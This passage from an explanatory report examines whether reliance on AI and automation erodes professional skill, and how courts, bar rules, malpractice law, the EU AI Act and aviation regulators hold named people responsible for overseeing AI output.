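The type of help may explain why the customer-support workers kept their gains while the inexperienced Norwegian doctors apparently did not. A worker can remember a good reply and use it with the next customer. A mark around a polyp shows the doctor where to look in one patient, but not how to find the next polyp. Many of the workers were also new to the job, so they had much more to learn than the Polish doctors and much less existing skill to lose.

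### Accountants without their software

Neither the doctors nor the customer-support workers went long without practising. Researchers often cite an older case, from before chatbots, where workers did. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants whose employer stopped using software that had automated part of their work for years. The accountants found that they could no longer do some routine tasks themselves.

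This case fits the definition of deskilling better than the Polish study does, because the software had taken over the tasks completely. But it is a single case, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Anyone who joined later may never have learned the tasks, which would be a failure to acquire skill rather than a loss of it. Any loss of skill could also stay hidden while the software worked, because the accounts were presumably in order and the employer had no reason to ask whether its staff could have prepared them alone.

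### Judges who override the algorithm

Professionals who reject a machine's advice may appear to be using their expertise. Court records can be used to check this for judges, because the records list what the algorithm recommended, what the judge decided, and what the defendant did next.

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant should stay in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The score is a sum of points for factors such as age and earlier convictions. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and Angelova and colleagues call either outcome misconduct.

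A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the researchers compare the misconduct of those 80 with that of the 80 whom the algorithm rates as the lowest risks. If the judge's group has less misconduct, her overrides improved on the algorithm's choices.

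Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people the judge kept in jail, and nobody can know what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' cases. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge sees the same kinds of defendant as a strict one but releases more of them. The misconduct rates of increasingly lenient judges show roughly what would happen if a judge released everyone.

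When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Overriding the algorithm was therefore a sign of superior knowledge in about one judge in ten. The good and bad judges overrode it about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified the good ones by counting overrides. The two groups also had about the same amount of experience, although the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

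The difference seems to be how the judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, jailing more low-risk defendants with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

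Some judges may have had aims the law does not allow, such as punishing people they thought guilty, which would make them look less skilled than they were. This is less likely to be the main explanation because Angelova and colleagues found similar results across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

### Managers who hire against the test

Hiring managers did not do much better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because half of the workers left within about three months and the companies had paid for their training.

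Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location choosing from similar applicants. These workers did not seem to be more productive while they stayed, either. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

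The records do not include job offers, so it is unclear whether a manager who hired a yellow applicant did so only after every green one had turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely, and found the same pattern.

They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, which could be chance. The comparison may make the test look better than it is, because someone who still wants the job months later is probably more likely to stay in it.

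These results are averages, so some exceptions may have been excellent decisions, and experts may sometimes be right to overrule a machine. But the results suggest that overriding a machine is not, by itself, good evidence of competence. To judge its managers' exceptions, an employer has to track their outcomes, and some of these cannot be observed, such as how well an applicant would have done if a manager had not rejected her.

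### Fear of losing skills

Many professionals worry that AI will make them less able. For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States in March 2026. It found that 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. With so few people in each group, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

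Patients were almost as worried, at 68%. Most of them presumably have no clinical skills to lose, so their answers reflect an opinion about medicine in general. Concerned doctors may likewise be thinking of their colleagues or the next generation. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* describes another survey, in which 70% of doctors were concerned about skill loss among students and residents.

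Survey results also depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. The same survey found that 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI. An earlier Wolters Kluwer report, summarised in January by Pennic (2026) in *Wolters Kluwer Report*, found that 53% of nurses feared AI would erode clinical decision-making. The surveys asked about different things, so the 70% figure does not show that nurses became much more worried within a few months. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that doctors use to check what AI tells them.

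Doctors' fear of losing their skills may also come partly from the news. ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026) reports the survey alongside the Polish colonoscopy study, as if each supported the other. But the study appeared seven months before the survey, and some of the doctors had probably heard of it. If their concern is partly a reaction to the study, it is not independent evidence.

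Doctors would have trouble judging even their own loss of skill. To notice a decline, they would have to work without AI and find out what they had missed, and a doctor rarely learns of an adenoma she overlooked. Doctors who fear losing their skills could even have better ones, if the worry leads them to practise without AI. The survey also found that 73% of the doctors and nurses were at least somewhat confident they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking it up, but in trials with planted errors, doctors missed many wrong answers.

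### Reports of thinking less

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. Many said they spent less time gathering information and more time checking what the AI had produced.

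This is closer to evidence of deskilling, because people who stop practising critical thinking may eventually get worse at it. But the survey measured how much effort people remembered making, not how well they could think. Someone who skips a careful check of a routine email may be saving effort for a harder task. The survey also doesn't show that trust in AI makes people careless, since people may trust it most on tasks that need little thought anyway.

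### Hidden AI use

Surveys also depend on people admitting that they use AI. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2025) found that people under-report it. When asked directly, they reported using AI less than they thought others like them did. They may overestimate how much others use AI, but they also have a reason to hide their own use. Almog's freelancers, for example, used AI less when an evaluator could see it.

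When workers hide their AI use, its effect on skill can look smaller than it is. Suppose that 80% of a company's workers use AI but only 60% admit it. Half of the 40% who say they do not use it actually do. If AI users score 10 points lower than non-users on a test of unaided skill, and those who hide their use score the same as other users, the company will see a gap of only 5 points between workers who report using AI and workers who deny it. If weaker AI users are more likely to hide their use, the gap could shrink further or even reverse.

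Computer logs are more reliable than memory, but they cover only the tools the employer provides. Someone who pastes work into a chatbot on her own phone will appear in the company's records as working without AI, and her results will count as evidence of what people can do without it.

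## Court cases and professional rules on who must be competent

When something goes wrong, courts and regulators have to decide who should have prevented it, even if researchers have not settled what people can do with AI. They usually pick a particular person, such as the lawyer who signed a document or the doctor who read a scan, and hold that person to a standard of competence whether or not the person can meet it.

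### Invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. *Mata v. Avianca* became the first well-known case in which a court punished lawyers for citations invented by AI.

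The lawyer Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the document, but he was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), LoDuca checked it for style but read none of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Schwartz had trusted ChatGPT because he took it to be "like a super search engine".

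Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca signed a filing that contained excerpts ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had already looked for the full text of one of the cases, *Varghese*, and had not found it.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake decision. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules require lawyers to ensure that what they file is accurate. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law.

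Castel sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith rather than lack of ability. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could not have imposed them for sloppy research alone. LoDuca had made no inquiry and had lied to the court about a holiday, while Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect. Catching the error would have taken little skill. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought reading its opening passages would have been enough to expose it.

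### Sanctions in 2026

Later courts have gone further. In 2026 a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's AI-generated citations. The judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

In *Payne v. State*, decided in May 2026, a judge failed to catch errors involving cited cases. The Supreme Court of Georgia barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and set aside the trial court's order. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of such rulings, lists two invented and two misrepresented cases in *Payne* and says both the prosecutor and the judge relied on AI.

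*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI.

Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer. Rule 11 binds them too, although they may have no legal training. In practice, courts expect less of them. Of the 50 most recent rulings that Charlotin's database listed in early May 2026, 18 concerned lawyers, and nine of those carried a monetary penalty. Another 28 concerned people representing themselves. None of them had to pay, and most received a warning.

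### What Formal Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512, its guidance on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that nearly every state has adopted in some form.

The American Bar Association's (ABA) competence rule requires lawyers to apply the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a client's case reasonably needs. For AI, the ABA interprets this to mean that lawyers must reasonably understand what the tool they use can and cannot do, though they need not become experts and can consult someone who knows more. They must also check the output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require, and may not let the AI do work that calls for their own professional judgment. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for the time they spend instructing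 the AI and reviewing its draft, but not for the time it saves them.

Delegating work does not lower a lawyer's duty of competence, because the client hired the lawyer and usually cannot judge the work. Lawyers are already responsible for work they delegate to paralegals and outside contractors, and the ABA treats AI in much the same way. If delegation lowered the duty, a lawyer could escape responsibility for a task by giving it to an unreliable helper.

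The ABA does not expect lawyers to repeat everything the AI has done. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If she has already read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, she may not need to read all the rest. Even if she finds no errors in 50 summaries, however, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, so 1,000 summaries might include 60 bad ones.

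The ABA also suggests that tools designed for legal work may need less checking, but that advice looks risky for citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study led by Varun Magesh, in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. In three of the 50 rulings from spring 2026, lawyers had to pay over invented cases that reportedly came from LexisNexis or CoCounsel, both products for lawyers.

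### The reasonably competent doctor

Patients who sue a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed in it, and so caused the harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard of care as what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, jurors without medical training usually decide whether the doctor met that standard after hearing opposing experts. In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

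The test for negligence compares what a doctor did with what a competent peer would have done, whatever the doctor's own ability. A weak doctor can therefore be negligent even when she does her best, but a mistake that any competent colleague might have made is not negligence. The hypothetical doctor who let 70 of an AI's errors through would be negligent only for those a competent peer would have caught. As more doctors use AI, the standard may shift towards how a competent doctor uses it.

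In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might apply the standard to a radiologist who had AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly chose whether the story mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often such an AI is wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed:

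| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. We can reasonably expect more of someone who has received a warning, but how much more depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose that 5% of scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the scans without one. Only about a third of its flags would be correct, so a good radiologist would have to reject most of them. Bernstein suspects that people who don't know the error rates think of AI as "magic".

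A follow-up published in March 2026 varied whether the radiologist looked at the scan once or twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had not met the duty of care when he or she had looked only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it. Looking twice showed more care, which is what the participants were judging, although missing a bleed twice is hardly better evidence of ability than missing it once.

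Tacconelli and colleagues found that AI advice can also protect a doctor. They repeated an experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and added German participants. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI advised | Doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
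|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although two of the six differences could be due to chance. A doctor who follows the AI may therefore look less negligent in court, even if colleagues consider the doctor less competent for doing so.

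### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns responsibility for AI systems and also tries to ensure that the people overseeing them are competent. These oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications. Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

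An employer who puts an untrained clerk in charge of a hiring system would therefore be at fault even if the clerk made no mistakes. But neither article sets a test of competence, such as a share of planted errors that an overseer must catch. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently catches 30% of false matches, together they catch 51%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a false match that convinces one person is likely to convince the other.

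These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

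### Hand-flying in airliners

Aviation regulators have had longer to think about skills that automation replaces. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. In February that year, a Colgan Air captain near Buffalo, New York, had also pulled the nose up, in response to a stall warning. That crash killed 50 people.

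In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a non-binding safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, after flight data had shown an increase in errors during manual flying. A rule it issued later that year requires airline pilots to practise in a simulator flying by hand at low speed, coping without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

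Simulator training lets an airline see what its pilots can do without automation. Neither Rule 11 nor negligence law provides a similar check on lawyers or doctors. Oversight of everyday flying was weaker, and in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

More hand-flying may not be enough. The Air France crew had trouble controlling the aircraft, but they also failed to recognise what was happening to it. If automation weakens pilots' ability to diagnose problems more than their manual skill, as Margondai and colleagues report, pilots need to practise unexpected failures in the simulator at least as much as routine landings by hand.

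### Blame for errors that nobody could have caught

In each of these fields, institutions require a named person to be competent, and that duty remains the same even if the person's ability declines. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nominally in charge of an automated system can similarly take the blame, protecting the system and its makers, even when that person had little control over what happened.

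The objection is strongest in medicine. Some scans contain abnormalities that no one could have spotted at the time, but jurors see those scans in hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's point that even laypeople can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and that jurors then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the patient's lawyer also has a record of exactly where the radiologist should have looked.

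Defenders of strict duties reply that such duties give people a reason to check. Castel quotes the US Supreme Court's view that Rule 11 creates an "incentive to stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing. This incentive works well for citations because a lawyer can look up a case in a minute and usually learn for certain whether it exists.

But the incentive to check weakens as AI improves. Suppose that checking a document's citations takes $50 of a lawyer's time, that a court would notice half of all fakes, and that the fine is $2,500. If there is a 5% chance that the document contains a fake, filing it unchecked costs her an average of $62.50 in fines, so checking is cheaper. If the chance is 1%, the average falls to $12.50, and the fine would have to exceed $10,000 to make checking worthwhile. The risk of embarrassment and of losing her licence strengthens the incentive,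 and many lawyers would check anyway for their clients' sake.

In medicine, liability may give doctors a reason to agree with the AI instead of checking it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-juror studies, argues that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, so patients go through unnecessary follow-up tests that everyone pays for. In the second study, mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed abnormality if the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. This is a better incentive, and reading the scan first also keeps radiologists in practice at reading scans themselves. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

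### Counting failures

These cases don't show how often people fail to supervise AI. Charlotin includes a case only if a court addressed the AI use, so his database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and invented cases that lawyers found and deleted from their drafts. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 43 if people have filed 100,000 documents written with AI, or about one in 4,300 if they have filed 10 million. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

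The decline during 2026 may also be smaller than it looks. In late December 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now holds 944 cases from before 2026 (the current total minus the 1,390 counted for 2026), so more than 200 of those were probably added after 2025 ended. The counts for recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

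The cases also do not show who is worst at checking. In Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, people representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures do not establish comparative error rates, and some of his entries are only suspected AI errors. People representing themselves may account for more entries because they use AI more or are worse at hiding it.

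Medicine has even less of a public record because most malpractice claims settle out of court. That is one reason researchers use mock jurors, who read a short scenario and judge it without deliberating as a group. Air accident investigators have a fuller record, but they too mostly study flights where the pilots failed to recover.
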